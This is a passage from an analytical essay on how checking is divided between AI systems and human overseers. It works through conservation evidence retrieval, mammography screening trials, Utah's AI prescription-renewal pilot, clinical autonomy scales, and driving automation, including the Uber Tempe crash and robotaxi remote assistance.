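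In *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025) gave ten models and six experts the same 45 four-option multiple-choice questions. The experts had helped build the database and could search it as they answered. They averaged 94.8% and took a median of 140 seconds per question. With the best search method, the models scored between 86.7% and 97.8%. Only the weakest did significantly worse than the experts, and none did significantly better. One question is worth 2.2 percentage points, so the order of the top models means little.

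The search method made a larger difference. A keyword search retrieved the document behind the question 71.1% of the time, a search by meaning 80.0%, and a hybrid of the two 88.9%, compared with 87.8% for the experts. The hybrid takes the top five results from each method, and another small model rereads them and keeps the best two. A larger set of 1,867 questions, which nobody had checked for errors, shows how the search method affected the answers of GPT-4o, the highest-scoring model.

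| What GPT-4o had to work with | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its own memory | 69.8% |
| Two documents from the keyword search | 83.2% |
| Two documents from the search by meaning | 86.1% |
| Two documents from the hybrid search | 90.2% |
| The right document | 95.3% |

Answering with the hybrid search instead of from memory added 20 points, twice the gap between the best and worst of the ten models using that search. This affects how people should check such a system, because a manager who opens the cited document can see whether the model misread it but not whether the search missed a better one. In the larger set, the hybrid search failed to retrieve the source document for about one question in six. As with an omission in a medical note, nothing in the answer would alert the manager to that failure.

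All ten models are now out of date, and multiple-choice questions written from the database are easier than the questions managers ask. In the University of Cambridge's *AI driven conservation copilot revolutionising biodiversity solutions*, the zoologist William Sutherland describes a planned "Conservation Co-pilot". A manager could describe a site and its species and receive advice suited to the location and soil. Giving such advice requires judging whether a study from one place applies in another, which the 45 questions did not test.

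Evidence TAP, the Cambridge project that grew out of this work, describes the Co-pilot as an invite-only alpha that answers questions with cited studies. The announcement includes no accuracy figures for it. The project reports that its separate system for finding and screening research papers achieved 97% recall (the same measure as sensitivity) against a large manual review. It says this system will offer rapid summaries for urgent questions and expert verification where the stakes are higher. But if the experts verify only the papers the system found, they won't recover the 3% it missed.

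### Can a model judge extinction risk?

One widely cited test suggests that only experts should assign species to Red List categories. Uryu (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, questioned five models about 21,955 species. They averaged 94.9% on taxonomy, such as which family a species belongs to, but only 27.2% on its Red List category. Giving every species the most common category would have scored 32.2%. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached 42.8%. Accuracy was 50.8% for mammals and 19.3% for plants.

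Uryu concludes that language models can retrieve knowledge but have an inherent weakness in the reasoning that conservation judgments require, and that experts should keep sole authority over those judgments. The test can't establish an inherent weakness in reasoning, because it required the models to answer from memory, with no search and no population data. An assessor decides whether a species is Endangered or Vulnerable by comparing figures such as its rate of decline with official thresholds, and the models weren't given those figures. The taxonomy questions were also multiple choice. The result is good evidence against asking a chatbot for a species' status from memory, but weak evidence about what a model could do if given the data.

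*Yes AI can pass the Red List Assessor Exam* (December 2025) reported a later test in which Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, was given the official guidelines. It passed all eight Red List assessor exams it took, averaging 86% against a pass mark of 75%. Without the guidelines it averaged 59%, and a smaller model with the guidelines scored 61%. Weisz, in *Can Agentic AI Accelerate IUCN Red List Assessments?*, adds that such agents explain their answers with citations to the guidelines, which gives a human checker something specific to look up.

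The 86% came after some adjustment to the agent's instructions, so it may slightly overstate the system's ability. More importantly, passing an exam on the rules is only part of an assessor's work, which also includes finding the population data for a real species and deciding how far to trust them. But the exam result is evidence against the claim that models can't apply the criteria at all. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey published half a year later, still cites the 27.2% as a reason for human oversight.

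Software can also choose which species the experts should look at again. The conservation group Re:wild's *How AI can help update IUCN Red List* describes a model that ranks species for reassessment by how far its estimate of the threat differs from their current category. The model leaves out invasive species and disease, although a fungal disease has been one of the main causes of amphibian decline. It therefore rated many species as safer than their official category implied, and in many of those cases the specialists had information it lacked. Such errors take up some of the experts' time but don't change a species' status, because the experts still make the assessment.

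### Does the software aid the expert or replace her?

Xu and colleagues hold that AI should aid the expert's decision, not replace it. That is hard to reconcile with the zebra census if "decision" means each comparison. Software made 99% of the comparisons in the rally collection, and the people who made the rest needed no expertise in zebras. Having an expert repeat the software's 13,307 comparisons would be expensive, and the cost rule implies that she might change some correct answers to wrong ones.

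Their position is easier to defend if it refers to what happens after the count. At Lewa, a Kenyan wildlife reserve, identification records showed that too few young Grévy's zebras were surviving, mainly because of lions, so the managers changed how they managed the lions. Berger-Wolf and colleagues present this as a success for the software, but people weighed one species against another and chose the policy, which no identification program could have done for them.

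Although the managers had authority over the lions, they could not have seen a matching error in the zebra figures they received. To find such errors, someone would have to audit the finished groups. One part of the audit would take zebras recorded on both days of a rally and confirm that the photographs match, which is quick and catches wrong matches. The other would take zebras recorded on only one day and search the second day's photographs for them, including those the filter discarded. This is much slower, but only this part would find missed matches, which make an endangered species look more numerous than it is.

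## How is checking divided in medicine?

Hospitals have been slower to give up human checks than the zebra rally, where software settled 99% of the comparisons without human review. In most of the breast screening studies that use AI, at least one radiologist still looks at every mammogram. The arrangements differ mainly in how many people look at each mammogram and whether they see the AI's result before forming their own opinion. The table lists them from the most human checking to the least.

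| Arrangement | What happens, in order | People who check a case the AI considers fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a third reader | Two radiologists read without seeing the AI's result; either of them or the AI can send the case to a consensus conference | Two |
| PRAIM, a German study | The AI tags some images as normal; two radiologists read them all; the AI raises an alert if one of them clears a suspicious image | Two |
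| MASAI, the Swedish trial | The AI scores the image; one radiologist reads most images and two read the highest-scoring ones, with the AI's help | One |
| Low-risk images left unread | The AI clears some images; radiologists read the rest | None |
| Autonomous eye screening | The AI reads photographs of the eye and decides whether the patient needs a specialist | None |
| Utah prescription renewals, final planned phase | The AI questions the patient, then renews the prescription or passes the request to a clinician | None |

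### Adding the AI to two radiologists

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a German screening unit that added AI to ordinary double reading for 15,356 women. The two radiologists found 105 cancers and the AI found ten more. To find those ten, the unit discussed 861 more cases at consensus conferences and recalled 149 more women, or about 15 for each additional cancer. Double reading alone had recalled fewer than seven women per cancer.

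Nine of the ten cancers were invasive, and all nine were of a type that usually grows slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists caught, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. But among all the invasive cancers outside the slow-growing type, the AI found 35 of 40 and an average radiologist found 36, so the results don't show that the AI is bad at finding more dangerous cancers.

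*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* estimates from the same records that a cheaper design, with the AI replacing one radiologist, would have found about 110 cancers with 704 recalls, compared with 105 cancers and 689 recalls for two radiologists. Using both radiologists and the AI brought the total to 115 cancers and 838 recalls, so the second radiologist added about five cancers and 134 more recalls. These differences are small enough that chance could explain much of them, and the count leaves out any cancer that both radiologists and the AI missed.

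In an earlier study by Ng and colleagues, the conferences were smaller. When only the AI had flagged a case, a single radiologist reviewed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Cancer detection rose by 7%.

### Tags before the reading, alerts after it

PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, also kept two radiologists for every woman but let them see some of the AI's results. As *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains, radiologists decided for each examination whether to open it in the AI viewer. There, a "normal" tag marked the examinations the AI considered least suspicious (57% of the total), and the radiologist could see this tag before she began. The other feature, the safety net, operated only after she had finished. If she cleared an examination the AI considered highly suspicious,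 an alert showed her where to look, and she had to accept or reject the suggestion.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer. That is 12% of the cancers found in the AI group, although the other radiologist may have spotted some anyway.

The tags may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Among examinations that the AI rated normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 when at least one of the two readers used the AI viewer and 2.3 when neither did. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 seconds on one with no tag, so they may have read the tagged ones too hastily. The difference could also be due to chance, since the two rates represent only 20 and 25 cancers, or to selection, since radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. Even if the tags caused the whole difference, they led radiologists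 to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the alerts helped them find.

PRAIM reports that 6.7 cancers were detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Recalls were about equal, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Both comparisons depend heavily on statistical adjustment. The AI group contained more examinations that the AI had rated normal, and different pairs of radiologists used the viewer to different degrees, so the researchers reweighted the two groups to make them comparable. Before adjustment, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and recalls were higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4.

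The adjustment is reasonable, and when the researchers applied the same method to a sham comparison, it found almost no effect, as it should. But without the adjustment, the study shows a smaller benefit and a real drawback. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives a related reason for caution about studies like this one: across the literature, the more precise gains in detection come from studies without random assignment, as expected if the groups differed to begin with.

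In colonoscopy, AI software marks possible growths on live video as the camera moves through the bowel, so the physician can't finish an unaided reading first. Sánchez describes two randomized trials that measured the share of patients in whom physicians found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. With the software, the share rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial of 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another of 1,058. In the first trial, most of the gain was in adenomas smaller than a centimeter. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed cancer. A separate study suggests that physicians who get used to the software find fewer adenomas when they work without it.

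### MASAI and the single reader

MASAI randomly assigned women in the Swedish screening program to ordinary double reading or to the AI procedure, in which a second radiologist read only the mammograms with the top score of 10. The AI procedure cut the number of readings by 44%, from two per woman to roughly 1.1.

The first of the trial's three reports covered the initial 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference was not quite statistically significant, so the researchers reported only that detection had not fallen. The recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The second report covered all 105,934 women, and the third added interval cancers, which are found between screenings.

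| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Detection was 29% higher with AI (confidence interval 9% to 51%). Interval cancers are the better test of whether a single reader overlooks things, because a more careful reading could have found many of them. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. MASAI is therefore good evidence that most women can go without a second reader without a large rise in missed cancers, but weak evidence that AI reduced them. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but the trial reported these counts only descriptively.

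The improvement in sensitivity is harder to interpret than it looks. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that were found at screening, so with AI it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. The AI procedure found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. If all the additional cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by about 1.4 as well. The most favorable end of the confidence interval is a fall of only 0.6.

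So most of the additional cancers would probably not have appeared before the next screening. Some would have shown up then or later, and those women may benefit from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to surgery and other treatment the woman did not need. Both kinds of detection count as successes in the sensitivity figure.

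MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Comparing the two groups at their next screening could help show whether the AI mostly found cancers early. If it did, the women it had helped to screen should have fewer cancers left to find. Because the software also helped with the reading, a clinic that used it only to sort mammograms might not get the same result.

### When nobody reads the image

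PRAIM calculated what would have happened if radiologists had skipped every examination that the AI tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. In the AI group, radiologists had recalled 1,905 women with tagged examinations and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. At an average of 39 seconds per reading, two radiologists would have spent about 170 hours reading tagged examinations for each cancer found. A program short of radiologists could probably find more cancers by spending those hours elsewhere.

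PRAIM's calculation predicts that recalls would fall, but it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images just as they did before. In the Spanish trial that Allegretto reports, nobody read the low-risk mammograms and recalls rose, which suggests some caution about that assumption.

Leaving low-risk images unread is also a much smaller step than letting AI read alone, because radiologists still judge every image that might show cancer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled nine studies of AI reading alone and found a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%. A program that relied only on those AI readings would recall 7.6% of healthy women, about five times the false-alarm rate in MASAI. The review concludes that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader or to sort cases, but not to replace the radiologist. It covers work published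 through 2025 and lists interval cancers as an open question, which MASAI's third report has since partly answered.

Screening for diabetic eye disease has gone further. Diabetes can damage the retina, and treatment can often save a patient's sight if doctors find the damage in time. Sánchez cites a trial of 900 diabetic patients in which an AI system screened for the disease without a specialist reviewing its results at the point of care. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. Both met the targets set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

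Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The system would refer 87 of them and miss 13, and it would also refer 84 healthy people. An eye specialist checks all 171 referrals as part of her normal work, but nobody checks the other 829 patients. This division is sensible if the disease progresses slowly and patients come back regularly, since the next screening may catch a case the system missed. If a patient doesn't come back, the AI's decision not to refer them is never checked.

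### Utah's prescription renewals

Software that renews a prescription is treating the patient, whereas a screening result only determines whether the patient has more tests. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI service called Doctronic, under an agreement that exempts the company from some state rules while it tests the technology. The service covers about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma, and charges a $4 fee, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The AI may renew only what a licensed provider has already prescribed, and it may not change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

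The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about her prescriptions and medical history, and looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If it finds a problem, it transfers her to a doctor. What happens to the other requests depends on the phase of the pilot.

| Phase | Planned human review |
|---|---|
| 1 | A physician reviews the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out |
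| 2 | A physician reviews the next 1,000 after the renewals have gone out |
| 3 | None, unless the system's own rules call for a clinician |

Utah has made little progress toward reducing human oversight. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the medicines fall into nine classes and that the pilot needed 250 renewals in each to leave Phase 1. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. But by the end of September the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to figures that journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic repeats. If only completed renewals count toward the quota, at most two of the nine classes can have reached it. In October, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described reduced human oversight as a step the state planned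 to take if safety thresholds held.

In early results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reports. Physicians agreed with the AI in 91% of cases, and Yesil says agreement rose to 97% after a second review. The second review probably covered only the disagreements. If so, the agreement rate could hardly have fallen, because nobody rechecked the cases where the first physician and the AI agreed.

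The physicians also worked for Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the state has begun an independent review, which Nonalgorithmic says relies on ten volunteer clinicians. In 13 of the renewals physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. An error rate can't be calculated without the number of renewals reviewed.

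The quota of 250 renewals per class is also a weak test for rare errors. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a mistake would rule out only an error rate above 1.2% in that class. With about 190 medicines in nine classes, the average medicine would account for only 12 of the 250, so a problem with one drug could easily go unnoticed.

The reviewing physician might miss other problems too. Patients who take levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, or sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, need blood tests to use them safely. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who examined the public documents and found no sign that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. If the physician sees only what the chatbot collected, she will overlook the same missing blood test, and her approval will count as agreement with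 the AI. Phase 1 would then measure this risk poorly, however many requests it covered.

Perrone reports that 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in March to halt the program, and that the five-member board overseeing it consists of AI specialists, none of them physicians. The state declined (KUER, *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026). In its written reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a fair answer for Phase 1, but it will no longer hold once the later phases begin.

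After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefit, because the state had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Establishing safety first makes some sense, but Utah will have to decide whether to reduce human review before it knows how much patients gain from the service.

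Utah is meanwhile expanding the experiment to three more companies and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). One of the companies, Nolla Health, is moving into first prescriptions for acne, according to Yesil. A first prescription is a larger step than a renewal because no doctor has already examined the patient and chosen the drug.

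### A scale of clinical autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026) proposes a scale of how much authority a clinical AI system has. The examples in the table follow from the paper's definitions but are not taken from the paper.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Supplies information | A summary of the patient's record |
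| A1, advisory decision support | Gives advice, which a clinician may act on | The alerts that Penda Health's clinicians see |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a clinician must authorize for that patient | Utah's pilot in Phase 1 |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits without authorization for each case | Utah's pilot in Phases 2 and 3 |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts as it goes | Software that keeps adjusting a patient's blood pressure drugs |

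One of the scale's two important boundaries lies between A1 and A2, and Liu and Liu call it the action-enablement boundary. Below it, a clinician who agrees with the AI's advice still has to write the order herself, while above it the order is ready and needs only her approval. Having the order ready saves time but removes a step at which she might have noticed a mistake. This is presumably why Liu and Liu require her authorization to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

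The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Above it, the AI can act without anyone authorizing that particular action at the time. In Utah, the pilot would cross this boundary at the start of Phase 2. A physician would still review every renewal, but a review done after the patient has collected the pills may prevent later mistakes without stopping an error in that renewal. By this scale, the start of Phase 2 is a more important change than the later move to full automation, which has been the focus of public debate about the pilot.

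Liu and Liu assign a level to each combination of task and action, not to a whole product, so one system can have several levels. In MASAI, the software only advised radiologists about cancer, which is A1. But its score also determined that most women would have one reader instead of two, and nobody approved that decision case by case. By their definitions, this part of the procedure looks like A3. Someone else might classify it differently, and Liu and Liu say that independent researchers still need to test whether people applying the scale agree.

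The older ten-level scale of automation also separated acting with approval from acting first, but it covered only authority. Liu and Liu tie each level to two documents as well. The automation scope of practice records what the AI may do and under what conditions. The autonomy safety case sets out the evidence from the place where the AI will work and the risks that remain. If the conditions stop holding, the hospital should lower the AI's level or suspend it. Liu and Liu add that a system need not move up the scale, and that A1 or A2 may be the right level for it to stay at. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts its most important division in much the same place, between advice and delegated action.

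This is still only a proposal. Its worked examples show how to classify a system, but they do not establish that any system is safe at its level.

### Oversight after launch

Lowering an AI's level when conditions change requires someone to notice the change. It also helps to know how well the system worked originally, and few systems have evidence comparable to MASAI's. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for studies of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had links to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Such a search will miss trials that don't name the product, so the true numbers are probably somewhat higher, but they would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion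 that few devices have been tested this way.

Monitoring after launch matters more when so little testing happens beforehand. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the system once it was in use. In response, the reviewers proposed a six-point checklist that runs from initial design to maintenance after launch.

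The review makes it unlikely that formal human oversight is standard practice, but it doesn't support Yesil's conclusion that oversight disappears as soon as the software goes live. The studies may have left out oversight that existed, since researchers writing up a deployment tend to concentrate on how well it performed. The sample is also small. If one deployment in five had formal oversight, a random sample of 12 would still contain none about 7% of the time.

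A hospital that wanted to monitor the performance of its clinical AI would find little guidance. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* collected 39 sources on the subject. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. It found one guideline, which offered little advice on which measures or statistical methods to use.

Utah's final phase would test this. To find mistakes in the renewals that no clinician saw, the state would need physicians to review a random sample of them alongside the patients' blood tests and medical notes.

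## How is checking divided in driving?

A person who supervises a self-driving car has to stay alert through long stretches when nothing is wrong, notice when the car is about to make a mistake, and then correct it, and may have a second or two to do so. A physician who reviews a prescription renewal in Utah, by contrast, can take a few minutes to check a finished recommendation. Most people who supervise these cars are ordinary drivers, whose licenses show that they can drive, which is a different skill from watching software drive.

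### What each level asks of the person

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021), an engineering association's standard that defines six levels of automation. The table follows the chart that SAE International (2021) issued for the public.

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
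| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary help | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Drive, and supervise the feature constantly |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Supervise constantly, and steer or brake whenever safety requires it |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | Take over when the car requests it |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions | Nothing while the system is driving |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions | Nothing |

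According to *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from the education campaign PAVE, the person in a Level 2 car is still the driver, even with her feet off the pedals and her hands off the wheel. She has to find the car's errors herself. At Level 3, the car has to recognize when it can't continue and tell her, and she doesn't have to watch the road until it does. At Level 4, the car must also get itself to safety when it can't continue.

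Level 3 is therefore a form of deferral, and the system will not request a takeover when it is wrong but has high confidence. The request also has to come early enough for the driver to respond. Under an older edition of the standard, SAE International (2016), a Level 3 system was expected to keep driving for at least several seconds after its request. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 145 meters in five seconds, and the driver may spend part of that time working out what the problem is.

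### The Tempe crash, second by second

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car drove itself on routes Uber had mapped in advance, but Uber required an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and intervene in an emergency. The operator had the supervisory duties of a Level 2 driver in a car meant to drive like a Level 4 vehicle.

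The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down toward her phone |
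| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian about 107 meters ahead and classifies her as a vehicle outside the SUV's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown", and between predicting that she will stay still and that she will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, first standing still, then traveling along the next lane | Looking down |
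| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the SUV's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle directly ahead; can no longer steer around her; holds back braking for one second without alerting the operator | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
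| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes control, at 39 miles an hour | Turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but the software failed to predict her path correctly. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, and discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Each time it changed her classification from "vehicle" to "unknown" or "bicycle", it treated her as a new object with no history, even though she had been walking steadily across the road. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians who might cross away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted her crossing from her movement only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

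Uber's engineers added the one-second delay deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When a hazard called for very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard again or the operator took over. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limit, it sounded an alert and slowed gently rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. The engineers had accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms and relied on the operator to catch the misses, but the software did not alert her when the delay began.

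The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the delay affected the impact. When the delay began, the car was about 22 meters from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of about 8.4 meters per second squared, more than the software's limit of 7 but less than the 9 that police found possible on that road. Braking at the limit of 7 would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 18 miles an hour. Both figures assume that the brakes reach full force instantly. Real brakes take time to reach full force, and the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the achievable reduction was smaller.

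### What the Board blamed

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that her phone, on which she was streaming a television show, had distracted her throughout the trip. The Board said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

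The case against the operator is strong, because the Board calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin a response that prevented the crash. But Uber had also weakened other protections. Five months earlier it had cut the crew from two people to one. It recorded its operators on video but rarely reviewed the footage. It switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

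Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. With its factory system on and no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than ten miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but a British research center restaged the crash with a dummy on a closed course and also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed substantially.

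The 1951 air-traffic report proposed that machines monitor people instead of the reverse. Volvo's emergency braking works that way. It intervenes only when the driver fails to react, and boredom can't affect its monitoring. Uber's design instead relied on a person to monitor the machine and be ready to intervene.

### Watching a system that is nearly always right

The operator had completed a three-week course and driven the same route 73 times with the software in control, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance a few months earlier. The Board found no sign of fatigue, and she had been driving for only about 45 minutes. Yet while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the center console. If a hazard that needed an immediate response had appeared at a random moment in the trip, there was about a one-in-three chance that she would have been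 looking away. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened about 23 minutes later. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

One person's choice to watch television can't show how most people would behave, so the NTSB drew on earlier research into automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system by the person in charge of it. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation accidents, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect failures less well when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make its supervisor worse at noticing when it fails. The NTSB also named inattention and overreliance among the causes of two crashes of Level 2 cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

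Personal experience is a poor guide to rare dangers. Suppose that all 73 of the operator's earlier trips had passed without a dangerous error. By the rule of three, this would rule out only error rates above about 4% per trip, or one trip in 24. No one would accept a car that made dangerous errors that often, but a person who had seen 73 uneventful trips could easily conclude that the car didn't need watching.

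Even an alert person needs time to take over. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software warned the operator that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. This is only one measurement, and it was not an emergency, but it shows that a late warning helps little. In Volvo's simulation, the factory system would have sounded its collision warning 2.5 seconds before impact, too late for an operator who took three seconds to respond. The automatic brakes would have acted 1.4 seconds before impact without her input.

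A Level 3 arrangement would not have solved this problem either. The software didn't detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so it would not have requested help any sooner.

### Monitoring the driver

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds an alert and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking active and limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the camera begin to address the lack of oversight.

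The timing at Tempe suggests that an alert from such a camera can come too late. The operator looked down six seconds before impact, and by the Board's figures she had to brake hard about two seconds before impact to stop in time. An alert after she had looked down for four seconds would have left her no time to react, and an alert after three would have left her one second to look up, understand the scene and press the brake. The pilots in the 1951 report needed longer than that to react.

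The camera would have been more useful earlier in the trip, when it would have detected the 26.5-second look and alerted a supervisor while nothing was in the road. Driver monitoring probably prevents more crashes by changing habits than by rescuing people in the last few seconds. It also measures only where the eyes point, so it can miss a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

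This evidence doesn't settle whether partial automation causes more crashes than it prevents, because crash investigations leave out the collisions that Level 2 systems avoided. A fair test would compare crash rates per mile on similar roads for similar cars with and without automated steering, all equipped with automatic emergency braking. Otherwise, researchers would mistake the benefits of emergency braking for benefits of automated steering.

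### Who decides when nobody is in the driver's seat?

Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles that carry paying passengers, often with no one in the driver's seat. Their operators employ people to help the vehicles remotely. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this remote help works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can give a truck information or advice but can't drive it. If nobody answers, the truck should carry out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway.

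Waymo, which runs a large robotaxi service, described a similar arrangement to the senator. According to Waymo's letter, a car sends a question when it meets something ambiguous, and any available remote agent with the right certification may answer. The agents don't watch the cars. The questions range from whether a passenger has left the car to which path to take around an obstacle. The car keeps control throughout and can reject the advice. Answers take seconds on average, and the car resolves most questions itself before an answer arrives.

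Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Tesla told Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can drive a car at up to ten miles an hour, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained agents move a stopped car off a fast road at two miles an hour, but had never used it outside training.

Remote agents can't prevent a sudden collision, so with no one in the driver's seat, the software has to handle everything that happens within a few seconds. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car traveling at 17 miles an hour braked but still hit a student on foot, who suffered minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote agent in Michigan called 911 afterward and later directed the car to the curb.

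An agent can also turn a safe decision into an unsafe one. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent an agent a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, the NTSB reports. Nobody was hurt. In the cost rule, h is the chance of this kind of error, where a checker overturns a right answer. The car had the authority to reject the agent's answer, but this gave no protection because the car had sent the query when its software was uncertain.

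Markey's office wonders whether the agent lacked an American driver's license or saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. Roughly half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where the typical one-way delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 in the United States. But this agent was in Michigan, so distance is an unlikely explanation. Another car had passed the bus just before the agent replied, which may have made it look as though traffic could go. Six vehicles passed the bus in all.

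### How often do the cars ask?

All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their vehicles request help. Waymo argues in its letter that the raw number isn't important because the cars resolve most requests themselves. That is a reasonable objection to the raw number, but the senator also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, and the companies did not disclose that either.

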